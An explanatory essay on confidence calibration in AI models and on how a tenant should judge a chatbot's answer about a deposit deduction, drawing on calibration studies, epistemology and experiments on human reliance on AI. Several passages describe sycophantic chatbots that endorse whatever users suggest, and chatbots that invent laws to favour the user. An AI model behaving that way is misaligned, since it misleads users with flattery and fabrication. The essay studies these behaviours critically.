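Models released in 2024 and 2025 often stated confidence that didn't match their accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 of them on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic puzzles and mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions. People show the same pattern, and the simplest explanation is that confidence changes less than accuracy does as questions get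 harder.

The researchers also built a test whose difficulty they could control. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at which the person will die, and estimates the probability that the guess is within a certain number of years of the true age. Official life tables supply the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average estimate was 34%, but the true probability was under 10%. Over the whole test, models trained to reason before answering were almost perfectly calibrated on average (53.5% estimated, 54.2% true), while ordinary chat models were overconfident (66.5% estimated, 52.8% true).

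People may be less overconfident than the older models. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, gave people and five models newly generated reasoning problems, which the models couldn't have memorised. People thought they were right 70% of the time and were right 66% of the time, whereas the models overestimated their accuracy by 20 to 60 percentage points.

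Newer models vary widely in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six leading models 41 questions about a set of invented financial documents, three times each. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had only the relevant documents, it stated over 98% confidence on average and was right 83% of the time. Under the same conditions, when Anthropic's Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence, it was right 95% of the time, almost exactly as often as it predicted. Sánchez found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong because of formatting, such as a different date style, so the true gap for GPT-5.6 Sol is probably smaller.

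Other tests gave different results. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the models tested in June 2026 were overconfident when picking out AI-made faces, and that the best models added in July, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were better calibrated. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), two GPT-6 models were overconfident by 16 and 18 points when judging whether texts contained made-up claims. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found no well-calibrated model on tasks about mathematical and logical proofs, although GPT-5.2's most confident answers were correct almost exactly as often as it expected.

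In *ConfidenceBench*, the two best of 15 models had Brier scores of 0.103. Five did worse than 0.1875, which is what someone would get by guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence every time. That person would be perfectly calibrated without knowing any of the answers. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat a low Brier score as good calibration, but the score also improves when a model gets more answers right.

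The widest recent gap between confidence and accuracy comes from research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open geometry problems that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's estimates for these averaged 62%, but it solved only nine, or 10%. Its estimates still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUC of 0.71. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70, so a mathematician could have used the estimates to decide where to start. That evidence is thin, though, because five of the nine solutions came from two groups of closely related problems. Predicting that one will solve a problem is also harder than judging a finished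 answer.

A model may not have a single level of confidence. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) followed small models through short conversations and measured their confidence in four ways. In one model, stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when accuracy hadn't changed, while the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer often rose. If the tenant asks "how sure are you?" at the end of a long chat, the length of the chat may affect the number she gets. Together, these results give her good reason not to adopt a chatbot's "98%" as her own confidence without knowing how well such numbers have matched its accuracy on similar questions.

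### A proof that nobody has to follow

Mathematics also offers the strongest case for being confident without understanding. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes up to a given number can differ from its expected value. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that no paper came with the proof. Alpöge released it only as code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the ones before.

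The code was about 17 million lines long, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Reading it at one line a second, without sleeping, would take more than six months. The organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, endorsed the proof the next day. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes their announcement that they had "full confidence" in it.

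They could be so sure because a checked proof leaves only a few things to doubt, such as whether the checking program works and whether the statement it checked is the one people care about. Khaitan and colleagues, who also used Lean, give examples where the statement was the wrong one. In one, their model made the problem trivial by setting a quantity to zero, which their wording had allowed by mistake. The answer was correct for the question as written, but they didn't count it because it didn't solve the problem mathematicians had posed.

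This danger was small for the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib before any proof existed, so checkers had an independent version to compare with. A person who knows these facts can be almost certain that the hypothesis is true without following any of the proof.

Two months before the proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. Their concern is that mathematicians could be certain a checked proof is correct and still lack what they wanted from it, such as ideas they can use on other problems.

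So we can judge from results how sure to be, but people often also want to understand why an answer is right. A reliable verdict is enough if the tenant only needs to decide whether to write to her landlord, but to avoid a dispute over her next flat, she also needs to know why old paint matters.

### One deposit, many cases

A critic may say that averages over other people's disputes can't settle the tenant's dispute over her one deposit. The deduction from it is either lawful or not, and even if nine in ten similar claims are true, hers could be false.

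Being 90% sure already allows for that. If she knows nothing that sets her claim apart from the others, she has no reason to choose a higher or lower number.

Usually she does know something about her own case. Suppose the advice line is right 95% of the time, but she notices the adviser quoting a rule from a neighbouring country. Her confidence should now depend on how often the advice line is right when it quotes the wrong country's rules, which is presumably much less often than its overall record. The view has to account for everything she has noticed about her own case, and that makes it harder to say which other cases she should compare it with.

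### Which cases are similar enough

On the morning of 20 November, someone could have compared Alpöge's announcement with earlier claims to have proved the Riemann hypothesis. Maier says that such claims appear every year and that almost all of them are wrong. Or they could have compared it with proofs that Lean accepts, which are very rarely wrong if the statement is right. Depending on the comparison, the right level of confidence in the same announcement would have been close to zero or close to 100%.

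The tenant could likewise judge her chatbot by all its answers, its legal answers, its answers about deposits in her city, or only those that quote a rule she can look up. Calibration can differ greatly between such groups. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, the set of questions explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence across the main group of models, while the choice of model explained only 15%. A chatbot's good calibration on science questions is therefore weak evidence of how well calibrated it will be on questions about deposits.

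Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed this point against Goldman's theory in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). Any belief comes from many processes at once, such as "reading", "reading a chatbot's answer" and "reading a chatbot's answer about paint late at night". Each process has its own success rate, and Conee and Feldman argued that the theory gives no principled way to choose which process counts.

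A partial reply is that she should separate two groups of claims whenever she can tell them apart and knows that their accuracy differs. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time about national law and 60% of the time about city rules, she shouldn't hold both kinds of claim at 80%. This rules out many bad comparisons. For example, once Lean has accepted a new proof, she shouldn't judge it by earlier proofs that failed. But the groups shrink as she divides them. There may be only two past cases about eight-year-old paint in her city, which is too few to support any particular percentage. She then has to judge which differences matter, and that requires some understanding of the subject.

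### Right by luck

A good record can also be luck. Suppose the tenant is 90% sure of each of five claims and all five turn out true. Someone who is right only 70% of the time would also get all five right about one time in six. Luck is less likely to explain a longer record, because the same person would get at least 18 of 20 claims right only about 4% of the time. Khaitan and colleagues calculated that if their model's estimates had been accurate and the 87 problems independent, the chance of it solving nine or fewer would have been about one in 10²⁴. The problems weren't fully independent, but bad luck clearly can't explain the gap between the estimates and the results.

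In 1980 Laurence BonJour raised a different worry by imagining Norman, who has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. Norman comes to believe that the president is in New York, and he is right, as he nearly always is. Most people feel that he shouldn't trust the belief, because from his own point of view it is no better than a hunch. Defenders of the results view can require that a person also have some evidence of the reliability. The tenant would then need to know the advice line's record, or at least have good reason to think it is good. This answers BonJour, but it brings the view close to the wider version of the earlier view, that people can earn confidence by understanding the reasons for trusting a source.

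A third kind of luck is possible even when a chatbot's record is long and well known. Suppose nine in ten of the deductions that tenants ask a chatbot about are unlawful, and the chatbot answers "unlawful" every time. It will be right 90% of the time, so tenants who are 90% sure of its answer will be perfectly calibrated, even though they would have received the same answer if the deduction had been lawful.

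Measuring discrimination exposes the problem, since tenants who are all 90% sure have an AUC of 0.5. But 90% is the right level of confidence, given how common unlawful deductions are. A tenant who knew how common they are should have been 90% sure before she opened the chat, and nothing in the chat gave her a reason to move from 60%. Her final confidence can therefore be well calibrated even though the conversation gave her no evidence for it.

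## The view that confidence is earned only if a false claim would have fared worse

On the third account of deserved confidence, an answer supports a claim only to the extent that the answer would have been less likely if the claim were false. A chatbot that answers "unlawful" to every tenant therefore gives no support. This account is about the tenant's increase in confidence from 60% to 90%, while the results view is about the level of confidence the tenant ends up with.

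### From Bayes' rule to the tenant's 90%

The account follows from Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability for changing one's confidence in the light of new evidence. Write H for the claim that the deduction is unlawful and E for the chatbot's reply that it is. The bar means "given":

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(not H | E) = P(E | not H) × P(not H) / P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E), the overall probability of getting that reply:

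P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The odds after the reply are the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. Odds are the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it, so the tenant's 60% is odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the reply if her claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A tone that the chatbot would use for any answer doesn't affect this ratio, so it gives her no reason to change her odds.

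Suppose the chatbot endorses 90% of the true claims that users suggest to it and 30% of the false ones. The likelihood ratio is 3, so her odds rise from 1.5 to 4.5 and she should be about 82% sure. If it endorses whatever a user suggests, the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 60%. To be 90% sure, she needs odds of 9, which requires a ratio of 6. A chatbot that endorsed 90% of true claims and 15% of false ones would have that ratio, as would one that endorsed 60% of true claims and 10% of false ones.

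She might try to get there by asking twice. Multiplying her odds by 3 again would bring her to 93%, but only if the second reply had an independent chance of exposing a mistake in the first. A chatbot that has just said "unlawful" will probably say it again whatever the law is, so the second reply adds almost no evidence. She also gains nothing when it restates her own suspicion in better prose. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that examples chosen to fit a person's guess can make even a careful reasoner more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

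People don't usually weigh evidence as the formula requires. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Agreement from a chatbot that agrees with most claims is weak evidence. If the pattern holds for chatbots, the tenant is likely to overreact to the chatbot's agreement and underreact to the official rule.

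### Beliefs that track the truth

Philosophers call a close relative of this idea sensitivity. Robert Nozick gave it its best-known form in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), though Fred Dretske and Alvin Goldman had published versions in the 1970s. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, Nozick held that a person knows a claim by some method only if they would not have believed it by that method had it been false. Oxford Bibliographies (2020) lists this condition with three others: the claim is true, the person believes it, and they would believe it if it were true. A belief that meets all four tracks the truth, as a working thermometer tracks the temperature.

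A tenant who relies on a chatbot that always agrees fails Nozick's test, because she would have been just as convinced that the deduction was unlawful if it had been lawful. With the chatbot that endorses 30% of false claims, it is less clear whether she passes. That chatbot might or might not have corrected her, and a condition about what "would" have happened can't be met by degrees.

Sherrilyn Roush replaced "would" with probabilities in *Tracking Truth* (2005). On her version, knowing a claim requires being likely to believe it if it is true and unlikely to believe it if it is false. As Barnes (2006) explains, the same idea applies to evidence, which supports a hypothesis if it is likely when the hypothesis is true and unlikely when the hypothesis is false. The likelihood ratio is the natural measure of that support.

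Roush, in *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics*, uses a factory example from the philosopher Jonathan Adler to argue against the results view. One widget in a thousand is defective. Smith approves every widget without looking and is right 99.9% of the time, while Jones uses a detector that is right 99.7% of the time. Out of a million widgets, Smith makes about 1,000 mistakes and Jones about 3,000. But all of Smith's mistakes are defective widgets that he approved, whereas Jones approves only about three defective widgets. If the widgets were masks for hospital staff, the additional defective ones that Smith approves could lead to deaths.

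Smith's beliefs are more accurate, but his approval has a likelihood ratio of 1 because he would also have approved a defective widget. Jones's approval has a ratio of about 332 (0.997/0.003). Roush thinks this difference also explains why courts are reluctant to convict on statistics alone. If a video shows 24 of 25 prisoners attacking a guard and nobody can tell which one didn't, each prisoner is 96% likely to be guilty, but a prosecutor probably wouldn't charge any of them. A tribunal would likewise want more evidence from the tenant than the fact that most deductions are unlawful.

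A high ratio isn't enough by itself. In the same example, Jones's ratio is 332, but defects are so rare that she rejects about 997 defective widgets and 2,997 good ones, so three in four of the widgets she rejects are fine. Likewise, the tenant needs a sensible prior estimate of how likely the deduction is to be unlawful, as well as an informative chatbot. If nearly all deductions in her city were lawful, a chatbot with a ratio of 3 could say "unlawful" and her claim would still probably be false.

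Becker and Black, in *The resilience of sensitivity*, call sensitivity simple and attractive but describe decades of objections from almost every direction. Barrington, in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, presents thirteen new counterexamples. The best-known objection concerns what follows from the things we know. Suppose the tenant reads the deposit rule on the government's website. Had the rule been different, the page would have been different, so her belief about the rule is sensitive. If she is reading the real rule, she isn't reading a perfect forgery. But her belief that the page isn't a perfect forgery is not sensitive, because a perfect forgery would have fooled her. On Nozick's theory, she can therefore know the rule without knowing something that obviously follows from what she has read.

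The likelihood version avoids this result because it implies only that looking at the page gives her no new evidence against a perfect forgery, which is true. She can still be nearly certain the page is genuine, because forgeries of that quality are very rare.

Some critics, including Duncan Pritchard and John Greco, prefer a rival condition they call safety. A belief is sensitive if the person would not hold it were the claim false, and safe if the claim would be true whenever the person believed it in circumstances close to the actual ones. Safety is therefore closer to the results view. Greco argues that it is what we want in a good informant, since people rarely need to know what an informant would say in wildly different circumstances. That seems right for a housing lawyer with a long record. It helps less with the tenant's chatbot, because lawful deductions are too common to count as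 a wildly different circumstance.

### Persuading someone who reasons perfectly

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor and a judge to prove that a speaker can steer even a listener who applies Bayes' rule correctly and knows how the speaker chose the evidence.

A judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full result. The judge acquits everyone if he investigates nothing, and convicts only the guilty 30% if he runs a perfect investigation.

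He does best with a cruder investigation. It points to guilt whenever the defendant is guilty, and also for three in seven of the innocent. It then points to guilt in 60% of all cases:

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

Half of the defendants it points to are guilty, so the judge is exactly 50% confident of each one's guilt and convicts them all. She convicts 60% of all defendants although she knows that 70% are innocent.

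She reasons correctly. The prosecutor's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, which should raise her confidence in guilt from 30% to 50%, just enough to change her verdict. But her verdicts are no more accurate than before. She would have been right in 70% of cases by acquitting everyone, and now she is right about the 30% who are guilty and the 40% whom the investigation clears, which is again 70%.

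What he can't do is raise her confidence on average. When the investigation points to guilt she goes up to 50%, and when it points to innocence she goes down to zero:

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%

For any evidence, a rational listener who knows how it arises must end up, on average, with the same confidence they started with. The probability of each possible reply, multiplied by the confidence the listener should have after it, is the probability that the claim is true and that reply occurs. Added up over all possible replies, these products equal the probability that the claim is true, which is the listener's starting confidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is the only limit, so a speaker who is free to design the evidence can produce any spread of beliefs that averages to the starting confidence.

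The tenant can check her chatbot against this limit. If it endorses 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, she has a 66% chance of hearing "unlawful" and becoming 82% confident, and a 34% chance of hearing "lawful" and dropping to 18%. Weighted by those chances, her confidence averages 60%, which is where she started. If she knows before asking that any reply will make her more confident, then either 60% was too low or the reply isn't evidence.

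The limit also applies to groups. If a group of tenants starts at a justified 60% confidence, honest evidence can raise at most two-thirds of them to 90%, and only if the remaining third drop to zero. So if almost all of them end up at 90%, some have gained confidence they didn't earn, even if we can't tell which ones.

A chatbot's users are in a weaker position than the judge, because Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor can't hide or distort a result, while a chatbot can leave out an awkward rule or invent a helpful one. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) compares agreeable chatbots with the prosecutor.

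### A test that needs no answer key

Because rational beliefs must average to their starting point, researchers can test a series of beliefs without knowing which claims were true or what evidence people saw. The test of Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, compares how much people change their minds with how much surer they become. For a person whose confidence at time t is p_t:

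movement = Σ (p_{t+1} − p_t)²

uncertainty = p(1 − p)

Uncertainty is highest at 50%, where it is 0.25, and zero when the person is certain either way. For someone who updates correctly, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. To see why, take a single change from a to b. A little algebra gives:

(b − a)² − [a(1 − a) − b(1 − b)] = (2a − 1)(a − b)

The left side is movement minus the fall in uncertainty. Since b must average to a, the right side averages to zero, and so does its sum over any number of steps.

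Suppose real evidence moves tenants' confidence in a claim from 60% to either 90% or 10%. For the average to stay at 60%, 62.5% of them must go up and 37.5% must go down. The average movement, measured as the squared change in confidence, is 0.625 × 0.09 + 0.375 × 0.25 = 0.15. Uncertainty, measured as confidence times one minus confidence, falls from 0.24 to 0.09 for everyone, which is also 0.15. If a chatbot instead moves every tenant to 90%, uncertainty still falls by 0.15 but the movement is only 0.09, so the tenants have become much more certain than their changes in confidence can justify.

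| Change in confidence | Average movement | Average fall in p(1 − p) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 60% to 90% or 10%, on real evidence | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| From 60%, always to 90% | 0.09 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| From 40%, always to 10% | 0.09 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| From 40%, always to 70% | 0.09 | 0.03 | +0.06 |
| From 50%, always to 80% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

The movement test works well for detecting a chatbot that strengthens whatever each user already thinks. If such a chatbot moves people who are 60% confident in a claim up to 90%, and an equal number who are 40% confident down to 10%, average confidence stays at 50%. Comparing the averages before and after would show no change, but the movement test shows a shortfall in both groups.

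This measure does worse with a chatbot that always sides with tenants. People at 60% go up to 90% and people at 40% go up to 70%, so the two differences cancel even though everyone has gained 30 points. The simple average would reveal this increase. For people who start at exactly 50%, the difference is always zero, wherever their confidence moves.

The test also rests on several assumptions. Its basic form requires a claim that is either true or false. Starting confidence must match how often such claims are true, because if 90% of tenants who say "60%" are right, moving them all to 90% is a correction. People must report their beliefs accurately, since random errors add movement, although small errors make little difference. The test also needs enough data. In the 2019 draft of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total movement of at least 3, which would take 34 tenants if each moved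 from 60% to 90%.

Passing the test doesn't show that people have judged their source correctly. Suppose tenants mistake a random reply for good evidence, and by chance 62.5% of them become 90% confident in a claim while the rest drop to 10%. Their beliefs look just like those of people with real evidence, and the mistake shows only when they learn the truth. If 60% of the claims are true, the average movement at that last step is 0.39, while uncertainty falls by only 0.09.

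Researchers applying the test have mostly found that people's beliefs move too much. Among more than 3,000 forecasters following nearly 300 political events, Augenblick and Rabin found about 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) found that the movement in people's wage expectations was 518% of the fall in uncertainty. Neither group was using a chatbot. Augenblick and Rabin expect too little movement from people who underreact to evidence or read it as favouring what they already believe.

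AI models show that second pattern in their own reasoning. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, as they reasoned step by step about future events, contested opinions from an online forum, and whether a conference would accept a research paper. A separate model rated how confident the reasoning sounded at each step. A rational reasoner's starting belief shouldn't predict which way it later changes. In 51 of 54 set-ups, a higher starting belief went with a larger later increase. On the contested opinions, a model that began 10 points higher gained about one extra point per step.

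For questions about future events, the set-ups with more of this drift also made less accurate predictions, though He and colleagues found no such link for conference papers. Telling the models to think critically barely helped. Newer models may do better. But if the tenant's chatbot shows a page of reasoning that grows steadily more certain, its final certainty may still come from its initial guess.

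### What the chatbot would have said otherwise

The tenant has only one conversation about one deduction. If the deduction is unlawful, she will never see what the chatbot would have said had it been lawful, so it seems she can't know the likelihood ratio.

Patients have the same difficulty with medical tests. A patient who tests positive can't see what the result would have been if they were healthy, so doctors rely on results from people they know to be healthy. Someone could check a chatbot in the same way by collecting deposit disputes that tribunals have already decided, suggesting "unlawful" in each one, and counting how often the chatbot agrees, both in cases where the tribunal ruled that way and in cases where it didn't.

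*The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific* (2024) is about experts in court, but its argument also applies to chatbots. It treats whatever an expert reports, whether a conclusion, a probability or the output of an algorithm, as new information for which each decision-maker must judge the likelihood ratio. If the chatbot says it is 95% sure, the tenant should consider how often it says that about claims that turn out false.

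She probably has no such records, but she can account for not knowing how her chatbot behaves. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that it endorses everything and an even chance that it endorses 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. The chance of hearing "unlawful" is then 95% if her claim is true and 65% if it is false. The ratio is about 1.5, which justifies her in being about 69% sure. The possibility that the chatbot endorses everything removes most of the gain in confidence.

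She can also learn from how the chatbot behaves, such as whether it has contradicted her before, or whether it argues just as firmly for the landlord when she asks for his side. Chandra and colleagues model a user who infers from the replies how agreeable the chatbot is, and find that this reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

The problem of choosing similar cases arises here too. A chatbot might endorse 30% of false claims overall but 80% of those from users who sound upset. Becker and Black describe a related debate about testimony, in which whether a belief counts as sensitive depends on how finely one describes the speaker and the listener's way of forming beliefs. The tenant's ratio will therefore be rough, but it is still useful, because being 90% confident commits her to assuming that the chatbot was six times as likely to back her if she was right as if she was wrong. If she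 can't believe that, she is too confident.

### Three cases that divide the accounts

The three accounts often agree. If the tenant reads the official rule, sees how it covers her walls, and belongs to a group of people who are usually right when they do this, she deserves her confidence according to all three. They disagree in the following cases.

| | Grasping the reasons | Being right as often as expected | A false claim would have fared worse |
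|---|---|---|---|
| A reliable answer she doesn't understand | No, unless reasons to trust the source count | Yes | Yes |
| A clear argument from an invented law | Only for the step from the law to the conclusion | Yes, if most such claims are true | No, if the chatbot would also invent a law for a false claim |
| An agreeable chatbot that happens to be right | Only if it also gives good reasons | Yes, if most such claims are true | No |

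Suppose first that the housing advice line is right 95% of the time, both when deductions are lawful and when they are unlawful. It is then 19 times as likely to answer "unlawful" when a deduction is unlawful as when it is lawful, so that answer raises the tenant's confidence from 60% to about 97%, even if she can't follow the explanation. She deserves that confidence but lacks understanding. Roush also distinguishes the two. According to a summary on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, Roush holds that understanding why something is true means having a belief that responds to everything that bears on it. The tenant's belief wouldn't respond to the age of the paint, for example.

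In the second case, the chatbot tells her that a law forbids charging for paint more than five years old. Hers is eight years old, so she couldn't be charged under that law, but the law doesn't exist. If the chatbot invents laws whenever it can't find a real one for the user's side, she would have received an equally clear argument even if she had been wrong. This problem can be missed under the results view, because tenants who believe such arguments may still be well calibrated if most of their claims are true anyway. The third account is the better guide here because it gives her a reason to look up the law before relying on it.

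The agreeable chatbot that happens to be right is the hardest of the three cases. The tenant's belief is true, but not because of the conversation. Philosophers call this epistemic luck, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, most agree that a belief true only by luck isn't knowledge.

An agreeable chatbot may also quote a real rule. Its agreement still has a ratio of 1, but the rule is separate evidence. When she finds the rule in the official text, she can justifiably be much more confident, even though the chatbot was only flattering her, because the rule probably wouldn't be there if the law were on the landlord's side. How much more confident depends on what the chatbot left out. A chatbot looking only for rules in her favour could find one for many lawful deductions too, so she should also read the exceptions.

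## Whether confidence rises faster than accuracy when people use AI

The tenant can't tell from one conversation whether her 30-point gain in confidence was justified, but researchers can compare groups of people. They ask everyone the same questions, give only some people an AI, and record how confident people are and how often they are right.

The outcome depends heavily on how often the AI is right, and in most of these experiments the researchers decided that themselves.

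### Six questions about films

Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether people still say "I don't know" when an AI offers them an answer that is almost certainly wrong. They wrote six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's kit, because online text rarely mentions them. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all of the questions wrong. Across five experiments, 3,132 people typed in their answers and could always write "I don't know" or leave the box empty.

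In Study 1a, people in the AI group could send each question to the model. About 10% of these requests failed, so in the later studies the researchers showed one of three answers recorded from the model earlier. Studies 2 to 4 added a payment rule for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". Studies 3 and 4 repeated this rule beside every question. Study 4 also displayed the AI's answer automatically, much as search engines now put an AI summary above their results.

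| Study | Money at stake | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

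Only Study 2 measured confidence, on a slider from 0 to 100 after each question. With no money at stake, people without the AI averaged 29.6 and got 28% of the questions right, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. People with the AI averaged 75.9 and got 10% right. Comparing the two measures is imprecise because people rated how confident they were, not how likely their answer was to be right, and they also rated questions they had declined to answer. But 75.9 is too high on any reading of the scale for answers that were wrong 90% of the time.

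Two summaries of this result are in circulation, both from the paper. With the AI, confidence rose to about two and a half times its level without it when no money was at stake, and nearly doubled (from 37.7 to 73.5) when money was at stake. The finding that people with the AI were correct about a third as often (9.2% against 27.5% without it) pools Studies 2, 3 and 4, so quoting it next to the confidence figures combines results from different groups of people.

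Asking about confidence may also have changed how people answered. Without the AI, participants said "I don't know" about half as often in Study 2 as in Studies 1a and 1b, and the researchers suspect that the confidence slider encouraged guessing. The researchers removed the slider in Study 3, and "I don't know" became more common again.

In Study 2, with no money at stake, wrong answers rose from 55% of all questions to 89% when people used the AI. A fall in "I don't know" responses accounted for 16 of those 34 points and a fall in correct answers for the other 18, so some people who would have answered correctly must have adopted the AI's answer instead. Accuracy with the AI was about what copying it would produce. Of the AI's 18 recorded answers, one was acceptable (a green turtle) and another partly so (a white kit with the wrong trim), so someone who copied every time would have been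 right on about 6% to 11% of questions.

### What money changed

Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if a person is more than 50% likely to be right. People answered too often even without the AI, since only 42% of the answers they gave in Study 2 were correct. At the average rates in that study, they would have lost less than 10 cents on six questions without the AI and about 38 cents with it.

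Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people more willing to say "I don't know", and that the AI would weaken this effect. They found no evidence that the AI weakened it. Among people with the AI, money raised the share of "I don't know" answers by about 6 percentage points in both Study 3 and Study 4. Among people without it, the share rose by 9 points in Study 3 and 5 points in Study 4, although the 5-point rise could be due to chance.

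Money also made people with the AI more accurate, by 6 to 7 points in each of the three studies. This was partly because they asked for advice less often, on 4.9 of six questions instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3. Asking less often can't explain the gain in Study 4, where the advice appeared whether people wanted it or not, so some of them must have seen it and rejected it.

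People acted a little more carefully when money was at stake, but their average confidence hardly changed. When they used the AI, it was 75.9 without money at stake and 73.5 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The stakes were tiny, and a tenant deciding whether to pay a tribunal fee has more reason to hesitate. The researchers also didn't record whether people who rejected the AI's answer had looked it up elsewhere.

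### Right and wrong answers assigned at random

Testing whether people trust good AI answers more than bad ones requires an AI that gives enough of both. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) made the AI right on some questions and wrong on others at random. The questions came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

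Participants could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each of seven questions. The model had hidden instructions to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the AI and 238 had access to it. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the questions, and when they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

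Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". The 80% figure probably overstates how often this happened, because many people reach the same wrong answers by themselves. Participants without the AI got 54% of the questions wrong. Someone who had already settled on 10 cents and then saw the AI give the same answer was agreeing with the AI, whether or not they had thought hard.

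Accuracy is a better measure of the AI's influence. People without the AI answered 45.8% of questions correctly. Those with access answered 71.0% correctly when the AI was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, including questions on which they never opened the chat. The two kinds of question were about equally common, so overall accuracy with the AI was about 51%, some 5 points higher than without it. Confidence, which people rated once at the end, was nearly 12 points higher with the AI, at 77.0% compared with 65.3%.

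So confidence rose about twice as much as accuracy, even though the AI helped on balance. People were about 20 points overconfident without the AI and about 26 points with it. For each additional wrong answer people happened to receive, their final confidence was an estimated one point or so lower, but this difference could be due to chance.

In their third experiment, with 450 participants, Shaw and Nave asked for confidence after every question, because a single rating at the end can't show whether people doubted the particular answers they got wrong. Confidence averaged 82.2% on questions where the AI was available and 77.5% on one question where it wasn't. Accuracy was about 3 points higher with the AI, so confidence and accuracy rose by similar amounts. But people were no less confident when the AI was set to be wrong than when it was set to be right, although their accuracy differed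 by 37 points.

Their ratings were still somewhat related to accuracy, since a rating 10 points higher went with 22% higher odds of being right, which would raise a 50% chance to about 55%. The link between confidence and accuracy also seems to be weak when the advice comes from people. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026) measured how well confidence separates correct from incorrect judgments, on a scale where zero means not at all. People with human guidance averaged 0.09 and people with AI guidance 0.13, with wide overlap between the two groups.

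The third experiment also offered half of the participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after each question whether they had been right. This group rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group, and followed slightly more of its correct ones. Their accuracy when the AI was wrong rose from 31% to 46%, still well below the 64% they managed without the AI. Because the same people got both the money and the feedback, it's unclear how much each contributed. Their confidence, as with the film questions, did not clearly change.

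### Confidence in oneself and confidence in the AI

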